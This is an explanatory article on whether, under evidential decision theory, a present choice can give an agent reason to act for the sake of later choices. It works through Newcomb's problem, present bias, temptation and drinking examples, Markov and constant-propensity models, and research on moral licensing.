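# Whether an agent's present choices can control its future choices under evidential decision theory

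## What does evidential decision theory say about choices the agent has yet to make?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Arif Ahmed puts it this way: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), recommends the act whose effects have the highest expected value and ignores anything the act is evidence of but does not cause.

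Philosophers have mostly debated evidential and causal decision theory by considering single choices and facts already in place when the agent chooses. But a present choice can also be evidence about the agent's later choices. Someone who goes for a run on Monday has some reason to expect that she will run again on Tuesday. If she wants to run on Tuesday, an evidentialist counts that expectation in favour of running on Monday, whereas a causalist counts it only to the extent that Monday's run would help cause Tuesday's.

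### The two formulas

Write u(o) for how much the agent wants an outcome o, and P(o | a) for her confidence in o on the supposition that she performs act a. EDT's value for the act is then

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes. It makes no difference to V why an outcome is likely given the act. The act may produce the outcome, or it may only be a symptom of something else that does.

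CDT needs one further distinction. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, divide the state of the world into downstream factors C, which the act can causally influence, and upstream factors K, which it cannot. In these terms the two theories look almost the same:

EDT: V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) × Σ_C P(C | K, a) × u(K, C, a)

CDT: U(a) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, a) × u(K, C, a)

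Evidentialists and causalists disagree only about the first probability. An evidentialist lets the act she is considering change her opinion about things the act cannot affect, whereas a causalist keeps the opinion she had before considering the act.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of conflict is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whether people one-box or two-box.

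| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking dollars as the measure of value, EDT gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and so recommends one-boxing by a very wide margin. For CDT, the content of the box is an upstream factor. Let q be the agent's probability, before she chooses, that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever q is.

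The predictor in this example is 99% accurate, but with these prizes EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make the general point that a predictor can be much less accurate when the stakes are high. They suggest that employers guessing at an employee's trustworthiness, or parents at a child's intentions, often guess well enough to create a real-life problem with the same structure.

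Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the case for two-boxing with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she may as well take both even without such a friend. One-boxers reply that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with a thousand, and that it is up to the agent which group she joins. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein think the accusation is correct but that Newcomb's problem fails to prove it, since the right answer there is still in dispute.

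### Putting a later choice where the box was

The uncertain event in EDT's formula can be anything the agent cares about, including something she will do herself. Let b range over the choices she might make later. Then

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × V(a and b)

where the sum runs over the later choices. This adds no new principle. EDT's value for an act comes out the same however one divides up the possibilities, and here the division is by later choice. V(a and b) is the value of the news that she will do a now and b afterwards, measured by what she wants at present. What she will want when she comes to choose b enters only through the probabilities.

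Suppose getting up for this morning's run has a value of −2 for the runner. Next month she will decide whether to join a training group for the winter, and she now values joining at 10. She is 70% confident that she will join if she runs this morning, and 30% confident if she stays in bed. So V(run) = 0.7 × (10 − 2) + 0.3 × (−2) = 5, while V(bed) = 0.3 × 10 = 3, and running is the better choice under EDT. The difference between the two probabilities, here 0.4, is the predictive dependence of the later choice on the present one.

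The two probabilities might differ because the run affects her later choice. It may start a habit, improve her fitness, or lead her to meet the group's organizers. If the example involved a drug instead of a run, the first dose might leave a craving. Or the run may have no such effect, and a lasting trait such as conscientiousness may influence both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this second kind of evidence with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the next, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

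Economists face the same distinction when they explain why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) illustrates the possible reasons with urns. Each person draws balls from her own urn, and a red ball means that the event, here unemployment, happens to her. In one version, the urns hold different mixtures and everyone puts the ball back after drawing. A red draw doesn't change the urn, but it suggests that the urn holds many red balls, which makes later red draws more likely. In another version, all the urns start out the same, and drawing a red ball causes extra red balls to be added. Heckman calls this second process true state dependence, and he calls a pattern that comes only from differences between the urns spurious. Such a pattern doesn't show that one draw affects the next, but it still helps predict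 the next draw.

CDT treats the runner differently in the two cases. Suppose first that her trait fully explains the correlation between running and joining the group. If she is steady, she joins with probability 0.9, and if she is unsteady, with probability 0.1, whether or not she runs this morning. She starts out thinking the two types equally likely. Running would raise her confidence that she is steady to 0.75, and staying in bed would lower it to 0.25, which gives the 70% and 30% chances of joining. But her type is causally prior to her choice, so a causalist keeps the probability that she is steady at 0.5 throughout. The chance of joining is then 50% either way, and CDT values the run at 3 and bed at 5, whereas EDT valued the run at 5 and bed at 3.

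Now suppose the run itself causes the whole difference, through habit or fitness. The later choice is then a downstream factor, so CDT uses the same 70% and 30% as EDT, and both theories recommend getting up. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) gives the general rule that the theories agree as long as evidence for good outcomes tracks causal relationships.

### How a later choice differs from a sealed box

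Schwarz's friend could look into the opaque box because its contents were already fixed. Nobody can look up the runner's choice next month, because she has not made it yet, and what she does this morning might still affect it. If anything in her situation corresponds to the opaque box, it is her type. A friend who could see her type, and who knew that the run had no effect on joining, would tell her to stay in bed whichever type she was. A friend who knew that the run would raise her chance of joining from 30% to 70% would tell her to get up.

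In Newcomb's problem, the choice is stipulated to have no influence on what is in the box. We can seldom rule out such influence on later choices, and the most likely situation is that a present choice both influences them and shares causes with them. Heckman's figures on the employment of married women show this mixture. Among women past their childbearing years, past work made current work more likely, even after he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. But estimates that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect. Among younger women, the effect of past work looked weak, while the evidence for individual differences was still strong. These hidden differences also drifted, so choices far apart in time had less in common than choices close together.

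Everitt and colleagues formally model an agent who is unsure of its own future actions. A state hidden from the agent influences the probability of every action it takes, and earlier actions and observations influence later ones. Today's action can therefore be correlated with tomorrow's because the hidden state influences both, because today's action influences tomorrow's, or for both reasons.

Evidence about an agent's character can also causally affect her later choices. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe people who do not know how strong their will is and judge it from what they have done. Someone who remembers giving in, but no longer remembers exactly what the temptation felt like, takes the lapse as a sign of what kind of person she is. She loses faith in herself, which makes the next lapse more likely. Her later behaviour depends both on a trait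 she already had and on what she inferred about it, and she would not have drawn that inference if she had not given in. Bénabou and Tirole contrast this with Becker and Murphy's older model of addiction, in which consuming today also makes consuming tomorrow more likely, but the addict is following a course that is optimal by her own lights and would be unhappier if somebody stopped her.

An evidentialist can decide whether to run using the 0.4 alone, without working out how much of it is causal. A causalist has to know how much of the 0.4 the run would bring about. If running lowers her utility by 2 and the outcome she hopes for is worth 10, the run has to raise the chance of that outcome by more than 0.2. She is therefore indifferent if causes account for exactly half the dependence, and she should not run if they account for less. It is hard to see how she could find this out from her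 own case before deciding. Everitt and colleagues note a related problem for the modeller, who can take uncertainty out of the hidden state and treat it as plain chance without changing any probability the agent could observe. This change leaves EDT's recommendations the same but can alter CDT's, and they knew of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

One could take this as a point in favour of EDT, or as a sign that EDT ignores a distinction that matters. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed uses it to argue against CDT. While an agent is choosing, CDT gives no weight to what her act indicates about things it does not affect. Once she has chosen, that same evidence bears on her next decision. Ahmed argues that one can therefore construct sequences of choices in which an agent who follows CDT is certain to lose.

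### Present bias

So far the runner has wanted her later self to join the group but has been unsure whether she would. Often, though, an agent can be fairly sure that she will later choose what she now hopes she won't. The usual explanation is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, which makes preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer.

Suppose a drink is worth 1 on the night and makes the next day worse by 1.5, and that the drinker gives everything after the present moment half weight. She is choosing between a smaller reward sooner (the drink) and a larger one later (a good morning). Tonight's drink is worth 1 − ½ × 1.5 = 0.25 to her now, so she wants it. Tonight she values tomorrow night's drink at ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25, so she wants to refuse that one. But when tomorrow night arrives, the drink is immediate and worth 0.25, so she wants it after all.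 Her preference changes because the drink is no longer in the future, even though her tastes are the same on both nights.

This result depends on how the drinker discounts the future. José Luis Bermúdez explains in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* (2018) that an exponential discounter gives a day's delay the same weight whenever it occurs. If the drinker halved the value of things for each day of delay, tomorrow's drink would be worth ½ × 1 − ¼ × 1.5 = 0.125 to her tonight. She would want both drinks and would not object to her later self's choice. Under hyperbolic discounting, a day's delay matters a great deal when the reward is close and very little when it is far off, so preferences can reverse.

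The half-weight rule, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is a simplified relative of the hyperbolic curve. It makes calculation easier, but George Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), doubts that it can explain how people resist a temptation while giving it their full attention, and thinks that the original hyperbolic curves can. Studies also don't always find reversals. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Daniel Read and colleagues had people choose between a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one, first several weeks ahead and then again just before the smaller sum was due. Hyperbolic discounting predicts a shift towards the smaller sum, but they found no evidence of one. Drink may well be different from money, but the result is a reason to treat the nightly drinker as a possible case rather than assume that everyone behaves this way.

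Tonight, then, she would be glad to learn that she will refuse tomorrow. If refusing tonight is evidence that she will, V(refuse) includes some of the value of that news, and over enough nights this might outweigh the value of the drink. Whether EDT recommends refusing depends on how strongly tonight's choice predicts the later ones and how much she now cares about them. Whether refusing would give her any control over what she does tomorrow is a separate question. A causalist can accept every number in the calculation and still deny that it would, if a lasting trait is all that connects the two nights. An evidentialist might insist that this is a kind of control, or might follow the recommendation without claiming any control.

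## When does evidential decision theory recommend resisting temptation for the sake of later choices?

Arif Ahmed's chapter *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018) applies evidential decision theory to self-control, and part of it treats addiction as a Newcomb problem. Richard Pettigrew, in his review of the volume, explains the argument with an example from another contributor, Johanna Thoma. Someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television programme and then go back to work. When the episode ends, she would rather watch a second, but later she will wish she had stopped after one.

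Suppose she has just finished the first episode and expects to face the same choice in every coffee break for the rest of her working life. She wants to watch a second episode today but to stop after one on all later days, because she feels the temptation only when she faces the choice. If stopping today made it likely enough that she would stop on later days, she would prefer to stop today. According to Pettigrew, Ahmed doubts that stopping today would have this effect but thinks it is likely to be evidence that she will stop next time. CDT would therefore lead her to watch the second episode, whereas EDT might well lead her to stop.

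Bermúdez explains that a rational agent in classical decision theory considers only what she values at the moment of choice, so a past resolution doesn't matter once her preferences have changed. Ahmed's argument is compatible with this because it relies on the agent caring about her later restraint even while she is tempted, not on her honouring an earlier resolution.

### The condition for resisting

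Let L be what the agent would lose by resisting now, leaving aside anything this indicates about later occasions. Let G_n be the value she now puts on resisting, rather than giving in, n occasions from now. Both reflect her present preferences, including any discounting. D_n is the predictive dependence of that later choice on the present one:

D_n = P(resist at n | resist now) − P(resist at n | give in now)

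Resisting now costs her L. It also raises her confidence that she will resist on occasion n by D_n, which is worth D_n × G_n to her. If the values of the different occasions simply add up, then

V(resist) − V(give in) = Σ D_n × G_n − L

where the sum runs over all the later occasions. EDT recommends resisting if Σ D_n × G_n is greater than L.

CDT uses the same L and G_n, but replaces D_n with its causal part, E_n, which is the amount by which resisting now would itself raise the probability of resisting on occasion n. CDT recommends resisting if Σ E_n × G_n is greater than L, so the two theories disagree when L lies between the two sums. As with the runner, they agree if resisting now causes the whole correlation. If a lasting trait explains all of it, every E_n is zero and CDT recommends giving in. Ahmed proves a necessary and sufficient condition for disagreement in one appendix to his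 chapter. Another appendix, *A Model on which EDT and CDT Make Convergent Recommendations* (2018), covers a case where the two theories agree.

E_n could even be negative. According to the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice, willpower is a limited resource that depletes with use. In their best-known experiment, students who resisted freshly baked cookies and ate radishes instead gave up on a difficult puzzle much sooner than students who had eaten the cookies. If this theory is right, refusing one temptation makes it harder to refuse another soon afterwards, though it may still be a sign of a strong will. Bermúdez notes that a replication project across many laboratories found little evidence for the effect. Other experiments seem to show that regular practice strengthens willpower, which would make E_n positive.

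Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* gives an example with only one later choice. Jo has two days before an exam, and on each day she can study or rest. A day of studying has a disutility of 3 and adds 5 to the value of the exam result. Each day, she gives double weight to what she experiences on that day. On the first day, studying therefore has a disutility of 6 and a benefit of 5, a net loss of 1 whatever she does on the second day. But on the first day she values studying on the second day at 5 − 3 = 2. So L is 1 and G_1 is 2, and EDT recommends studying on the first day if D_1 is greater than ½.

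Gold points out that Jo can predict she will rest on the second day, since resting will be better for her then, whatever she did on the first. An evidentialist would also rest on the second day, because studying then would not be evidence about any later choice. If Jo is certain on the first day that she will reason this way on the second, D_1 is zero and EDT recommends resting on both days. The same reasoning can extend backwards through a longer series with a known last occasion. EDT can recommend resisting in such a series only if the agent has some doubt about what she will do later.

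The formula also assumes that each occasion adds its own benefit, which isn't always true. In another version of the example, Jo gets 10 from the exam if she studies on both days and nothing otherwise. If she still gives double weight to the present day, then having studied on the first day she will want to study on the second, because she would lose 6 and gain 10. If she rested on the first day, she will gain nothing by studying on the second. Her first choice now causes the second, so CDT also recommends studying. Gold suggests that people often see dieting or giving up smoking this way, because they hope for a benefit large enough to notice.

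### The nightly drink

For the drinker who gives everything after the present half weight, tonight's drink is worth 0.25 and each later drink −0.25. So L is 0.25, and so is G_n, the value she now puts on refusing a later drink. She cares as much about a drink next month as about one tomorrow. EDT therefore recommends refusing tonight if 0.25 × Σ D_n is greater than 0.25, or in other words if

Σ D_n > 1

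This sum is the number of later refusals she expects if she refuses tonight, minus the number she expects if she drinks. So she should refuse tonight if refusing is a sign of more than one extra refusal later. If there is only one later night, EDT never favours refusing, because D_1 can't be greater than 1.

Suppose she is thinking about tonight and the following seven nights. If she refuses tonight, she expects to refuse on each later night with probability 0.7, and if she drinks, with probability 0.3. That means 2.1 later drinks if she refuses and 4.9 if she drinks:

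V(refuse) = −0.25 × 2.1 = −0.525

V(drink) = 0.25 − 0.25 × 4.9 = −0.975

EDT recommends refusing. Now suppose a lasting trait explains the whole difference, and she starts out thinking that she is as likely to refuse as to drink on any later night. CDT then uses an expected 3.5 later drinks for both acts:

U(refuse) = −0.25 × 3.5 = −0.875

U(drink) = 0.25 − 0.25 × 3.5 = −0.625

CDT recommends drinking. It would recommend refusing only if tonight's refusal prevented more than one of the 2.8 drinks that separate the two predictions.

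The threshold of one extra refusal comes from the half weight. With other weights, the same drink gives quite different thresholds:

| Weight on everything after the present | Loss from refusing tonight (L) | Value tonight of each later refusal (G_n) | Σ D_n must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | ⅓ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |

People who care least about the future need the strongest evidence that refusing tonight is a sign that they will refuse later, because they lose more by refusing tonight and value the later refusals less.

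### The dominance argument for giving in

A causalist can object that the drinker loses 0.25 by refusing tonight, whatever she goes on to do. Here are the values for the two extreme cases:

| | Refuses on all seven later nights | Drinks on all seven later nights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse tonight | 0 | −1.75 |
| Drink tonight | 0.25 | −1.50 |

Drinking tonight is better by 0.25 in both columns, and by the same amount for any number of later drinks in between. One act dominates another if it does better however things turn out. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the philosopher Robert Nozick originally framed Newcomb's problem as a conflict between maximizing utility and avoiding dominated acts.

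Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, discusses a similar case about a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, she seems to have no reason to turn down today's cigarette. The same seems true if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, because one cigarette would be harmless. Lecture audiences emphatically agreed both times. As with the friend who sees inside the opaque box, a causalist can add that the smoker needn't wait to hear which message is true.

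An evidentialist can agree with the audiences that the smoker should smoke once the angel has revealed her future. Today's cigarette then gives her no further evidence about that future, so every D_n is zero and EDT recommends smoking. But the evidentialist denies that this implies she should smoke without the message.

Everyone rejects that kind of step in some cases. Jo might reason that she should rest rather than study for an exam, because if she is going to do well, she would rather do well without having studied, and if she is going to do badly, she would rather not have wasted her time. This is a bad argument because studying affects how well she will do. Causalists think that dominance reasoning fails when an act influences which column the agent ends up in, and evidentialists think it also fails when the act is only evidence about the column. On the evidentialist view, the drinker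 should count the whole difference of 2.8 drinks, even if refusing tonight prevents none of them.

The dispute over whether one-boxers' greater wealth in Newcomb's problem is a reason to one-box also applies here. People who refuse a drink tonight tend to drink less later, but a causalist will reply that they are steadier people, who would have done even better if they had also had a drink tonight.

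In the drinker's case, one person makes all the choices. If she follows the dominance argument every night, she drinks on all eight nights, which she values tonight at −1.50. She values refusing on all eight at 0. Gold treats Jo's exam as a prisoner's dilemma in which the parties are one person at different times. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A causalist can agree that the drinker should arrange to refuse on all eight nights if she can, but refusing tonight doesn't arrange this if it has no effect on the other nights.

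According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepted in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz thinks there could be others, and suggests one in which the agent's own past behaviour serves as the predictor. The agent can see $10 in a transparent box. An opaque box contains $1,000 if she took only that box when she had the same choice yesterday, and nothing otherwise. She can't remember what she did because she took a pill that stops memories from forming for a few minutes. Today's choice is evidence about yesterday's but can't affect it. The drinker's other choices, however, are in the future, so a causalist can't rule out influence on them as easily.

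Ainslie thinks that tonight's choice does causally influence later ones. He compares resisting temptation to one-boxing, with the agent herself as the predictor and the opaque box containing all the rewards she expects from resisting over time. If she knows that she is someone who gives in, she can't motivate herself to resist, and the box is empty. So, as in Bénabou and Tirole's account, what she learns about herself tonight helps determine what she does tomorrow. If so, some of the evidential connection is also causal, and a causalist may have reason to resist too. Ainslie and Ahmed could agree about how well tonight's choice predicts later ones and still disagree about how much of the connection is causal.

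Another worry is that refusing in order to get evidence makes the evidence worthless. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, mentions an experiment in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if this indicated a strong heart. If they did so to get the good sign, they were interfering with the sign. Holton suggests that temptation may be different, because resisting need not be evidence of any further state. Someone who refrains from smoking because she wants to think of herself as a person who can refrain really is refraining. That seems right about today's cigarette, but refusing it is evidence that she will refuse tomorrow's only if she can expect the same motive to work again.

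### Does the rationality of resisting support EDT?

Pettigrew observes that someone who thinks rationality requires us to resist temptation can use Ahmed's argument to argue for EDT, while someone who already accepts EDT can use it to argue that rationality requires us to resist temptation.

Even if resisting temptation is rational, that may not support EDT, because other views can also explain why it might be rational. Pettigrew describes a view that Thoma and Alfred Mele share, on which a tempted person has two kinds of preference. The preferences that move her to act switch in favour of the second episode, but her judgement about what is best stays the same, and rationality requires her to follow that judgement. Bratman's *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) questions whether an agent's ranking of her options at the time of action always settles what it is rational for her to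 do. If it doesn't, she might rationally stick to a policy of one glass of wine even when she now ranks a second glass higher.

Gold proposes that a person can reason as a team made up of herself at different times. Jo then asks what she should do as a person who exists over time, and does her part. In the version where she has to study on both days, studying on both is worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 to the team, studying on the first day alone is worth −3, and resting on both is worth 0. If p is the probability that she will also reason as part of the team on the second day, she should study on the first if 4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, if p > 3/7. She only needs to be confident enough that she will study on the second day, whether or not studying on the first is evidence that she will.

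These views differ from Ahmed's when a temptation will never return. Suppose this is the last coffee break before the viewer retires, and she will face no similar choices afterwards. Thoma and Mele can still say that she should stop after one episode, but the evidential argument gives her no reason to. Anyone who thinks she should stop therefore needs another reason, which may also apply to the repeated cases. On the other hand, Ainslie's audiences saw no point in turning down a cigarette once the smoker's future was certain, which suggests that concern about later choices matters a lot in ordinary thinking about temptation. But their response would make just as much sense if they were assuming that today's choice influences later ones.

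Intuitions about other cases may also count against EDT. In a well-known example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT appears to advise a person who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be a sign that she has the gene. Schwarz notes that almost everyone considers this bad advice. If intuitions about resisting temptation count in favour of EDT, it seem​s that intuitions about this case should count against it. The standard defence of EDT is that the smoker can already feel the urge that the gene causes, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. But the drinker may know her own urges too, so the same defence could weaken Ahmed's argument for resisting.

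Arguing from EDT to resistance avoids these problems, at least for people who accept EDT on other grounds. But the argument doesn't establish a general requirement to resist temptation. A drinker who is almost sure she will refuse on later nights, whatever she does tonight, has little evidential reason to refuse now. If having a drink tonight were a sign that she would be satisfied and refuse for the rest of the month, the evidence would favour drinking. Some would also deny that giving in is irrational. Pettigrew describes Chrisoula Andreou's suggestion that temptation may come from a rational mechanism that gives each of our competing desires its turn.

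It is also unclear whether the drinker exercises self-control when she follows EDT's recommendation. Bermúdez raises the general puzzle with a designated driver who declines a drink. If she wants to be the driver more than she wants the drink, she seems to be simply doing what she most wants. An evidentialist who refuses tonight is also doing what she most wants, once she takes the later nights into account. But she still finds tonight's drink attractive in itself, and if she became certain of what she would do on the later nights, EDT would recommend having it.

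## How strongly must today's choice predict later ones?

For the drinker who gives the future half weight, the threshold is one extra refusal. The earlier example exceeded it, with a D_n of 0.4 on each of seven later nights, or 2.8 extra refusals in total. That example assumed that tonight's choice predicts her choice in a week as well as it predicts tomorrow's. Suppose instead that it predicts tomorrow's choice equally well but predicts later ones only through tomorrow's. Refusing tonight then predicts only about 0.67 extra refusals, so EDT recommends drinking. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on how the correlation changes over time as well as on its initial strength.

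### When only the previous night matters

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state, and not on how the process got there. Let p be the drinker's chance of refusing tomorrow if she refuses today, and q her chance of refusing tomorrow if she drinks today. If she will refuse on some night with probability r, she will refuse on the night after with probability

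pr + q(1 − r) = q + (p − q)r

This rule applies every night, whatever she does tonight. So the gap between her forecast if she refuses and her forecast if she drinks starts at p − q tomorrow and shrinks by the factor p − q each night after that:

D_n = (p − q)^n

Richard Weber's lecture notes *Markov Chains* (2011) derive the full formula for a two-state chain, which gives the same result. If there is no last night and p > q, the D_n add up to (p − q) / (1 − (p − q)), which is greater than 1 only if p − q > ½.

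Here are four drinkers who differ only in p and q:

| p | q | p − q | Σ D_n | Nights refused in the long run | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 75% | Refusing |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 67% | Drinking |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 92% | Drinking |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 11% | Refusing |

How often a person resists doesn't determine how much evidence one act of resistance gives her about her later choices. The first two drinkers behave much alike, but under EDT they should make opposite choices. The results for the last two are more surprising. One refuses on 92% of nights but should drink tonight, because she will probably go back to refusing tomorrow anyway. The other drinks on 89% of nights but should refuse tonight, because her refusals tend to come in runs and she would be starting one.

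Nearly all the evidence in this model concerns the next few nights. For the first drinker, the first three values of D_n are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, which add up to more than 1, so she should refuse even if she considers only the next three nights. If p − q is ½ or less, no number of later nights is enough to justify refusing. This threshold depends on how much she cares about the future. It is ¼ if she gives everything after the present a weight of 0.6, and ⅞ if she gives it a weight of 0.2.

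Ahmed also uses a Markov model in his chapter on self-control. His appendix *Proof that on the Markov Process Model* (2018) gives a sufficient condition for EDT to recommend abstaining every evening. If the drinker knows p and q, her earlier choices give her no further evidence about the future once she has made tonight's. She therefore faces the same calculation each evening, so it makes sense that the advice doesn't change.

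### When each choice is a sign of a constant propensity

Now suppose that the drinker has the same chance of refusing on every night, like a coin with a constant bias, but doesn't know what that chance is. Each night's choice is a small piece of evidence about it. A convenient way to represent her uncertainty is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works as though she had already seen herself refuse a times and drink b times. Before tonight, her probability of refusing on any given night is a/(a + b). Tonight's choice adds one to either a or b:

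P(refuse at n | refuse now) = (a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

P(refuse at n | drink now) = a/(a + b + 1)

So D_n = 1/(a + b + 1) for every later night, however distant. With N later nights, the total is N/(a + b + 1), and EDT recommends refusing if N is greater than a + b + 1.

The earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 fits this model, with a and b both equal to 0.75. If she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every propensity from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a and b are both 1. Her probability of refusing on each later night is then ⅔ if she refuses tonight and ⅓ if she drinks, so she should refuse if there are at least four later nights. If a and b are both 10, she still thinks she is as likely to refuse as to drink, but she is fairly sure that her propensity is close to one half. She then needs at least 22 later nights, because the surer she is of her propensity, the weaker the evidence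 that tonight's choice gives her about later ones.

A constant propensity and a causal process can produce exactly the same probabilities. If the propensity is a lasting trait, tonight's choice has no effect on later ones, and CDT recommends drinking. For the causal process, imagine an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Each draw changes the chances of later draws, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Yet the chance of any sequence of colours is the same as for someone with an unknown constant propensity and a uniform prior. A causalist could recommend refusing only in the urn case, but couldn't tell from the pattern of choices which case applied.

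### How a long record weakens the reason to resist

Suppose the drinker started with a uniform prior and has observed k of her own choices. Each choice added one to a or b, so a + b is now k + 2. EDT recommends refusing only if N is greater than k + 3.

| Nights on record (k) | D_n for every later night | Later nights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 7 | 1/10 | 11 |
| 30 | 1/33 | 34 |
| 365 | 1/368 | 369 |

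Tonight's choice shifts the prediction by the same amount whether her record is good or bad. After 30 refusals in a row, she expects to refuse tomorrow with probability 32/33 if she refuses tonight and 31/33 if she drinks. After 30 nights of drinking, the probabilities are 2/33 and 1/33. Under this model, someone with the good record is right to think that one drink hardly changes the probability, and someone with the bad record is right to think the same of one refusal.

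If the series has a fixed length of 100 nights, a drinker who starts with a uniform prior and follows EDT will refuse on the first 48. She is indifferent on the 49th, and after that EDT recommends drinking, even though her record gives her strong reason to expect that she will keep refusing. If she can foresee this, she shouldn't believe that she has a constant propensity.

The model also depends heavily on the distant future. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that the temptation will end for good, perhaps because she moves away from the bar. She can then expect 99 more nights of temptation, and the evidential reason no longer outweighs the temptation once she has 96 nights on record. The same change barely affects the first drinker in the Markov model, whose total falls from 1.5 to 1.46.

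Whether a long record weakens the reason to refuse depends on what the drinker thinks the record is evidence about. If her propensity drifts, as Heckman found that hidden differences between the women in his study did, old choices gradually become irrelevant and tonight's choice keeps some of its value as evidence. But drift also makes tonight's choice weaker evidence about distant nights. If D_1 is 1/33, the later values have to shrink by less than about 3% a night for the total to exceed 1.

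In the Markov model, a long record helps her estimate p and q without making tonight's choice any less informative about tomorrow. Someone who has refused every night for a year has a good estimate of p but has never seen what she does the night after a drink. If she thinks one drink would probably lead to another, she has a strong evidential reason to refuse, and perhaps a causal one too. The Markov model seems to fit better than the constant-propensity model with how people who have given up drinking often think about a single lapse.

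### Zero and negative dependence

If tonight's choice gives the drinker no evidence about later ones, every D_n is zero and EDT recommends drinking. This happens in the Markov model if p and q are equal, and in the other model if she already knows her propensity exactly. For example, if she knows that she refuses on 70% of nights, tonight's choice doesn't change the probability that she will refuse on later nights, just as one more toss of a coin whose bias we already know doesn't change the probability of heads on later tosses.

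Dependence can also be negative, so that resisting today is a sign of giving in tomorrow. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.7, then D_1 is −0.3, D_2 is 0.09, and the signs keep alternating. The total is about −0.23, so refusing tonight is a sign of slightly fewer refusals later, and drinking is better by 0.31 instead of 0.25. In a Markov chain, negative dependence can never lower her expected number of later refusals by more than 0.5, because a lapse tomorrow would be a sign of refusing the day after.

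The best-known psychological reason to expect negative dependence is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had been given a chance to reject prejudiced statements were then more likely to favour a white or male candidate in a hiring task. Later studies reported similar effects on cheating, charitable giving and self-indulgent purchases. If licensing applied to drink, the drinker who refused one on Monday might feel that she had earned one on Tuesday.

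The evidence for licensing has since become much weaker. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of licensing studies that they could run online, using two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the 25 replicated ones. Of the replicated findings, 20% showed the opposite pattern, consistency, and 72% showed neither. One large project had earlier reproduced Monin and Miller's result with a much smaller effect, but Xiao, Li and Au (2024) then failed to reproduce it at all. Peer Community In Registered Reports' *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* calls this a "resounding non-replication".

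Licensing may still occur in some conditions. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) combined 217 estimates of how a good act affects a later one. They note that earlier reviews left out studies in which the researchers hadn't predicted licensing, which made the effect look more general than it was. In their analysis, licensing was reliable only when the later behaviour was something bad, such as cheating, and the average effect was a quarter of a standard deviation. Consistency was reliable only in studies where people first agreed to a small request to help and then received a larger one, with an effect of 0.44 standard deviations.

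Licensing may also depend on being watched. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* reports a 2025 meta-analysis in which the effect was about half a standard deviation when other people observed the participants and almost exactly zero when nobody did. This would help explain why online replications so often fail. It also suggests that someone who turns down a drink has little reason to worry about licensing if they are alone at home, but might have more if they are in front of friends.

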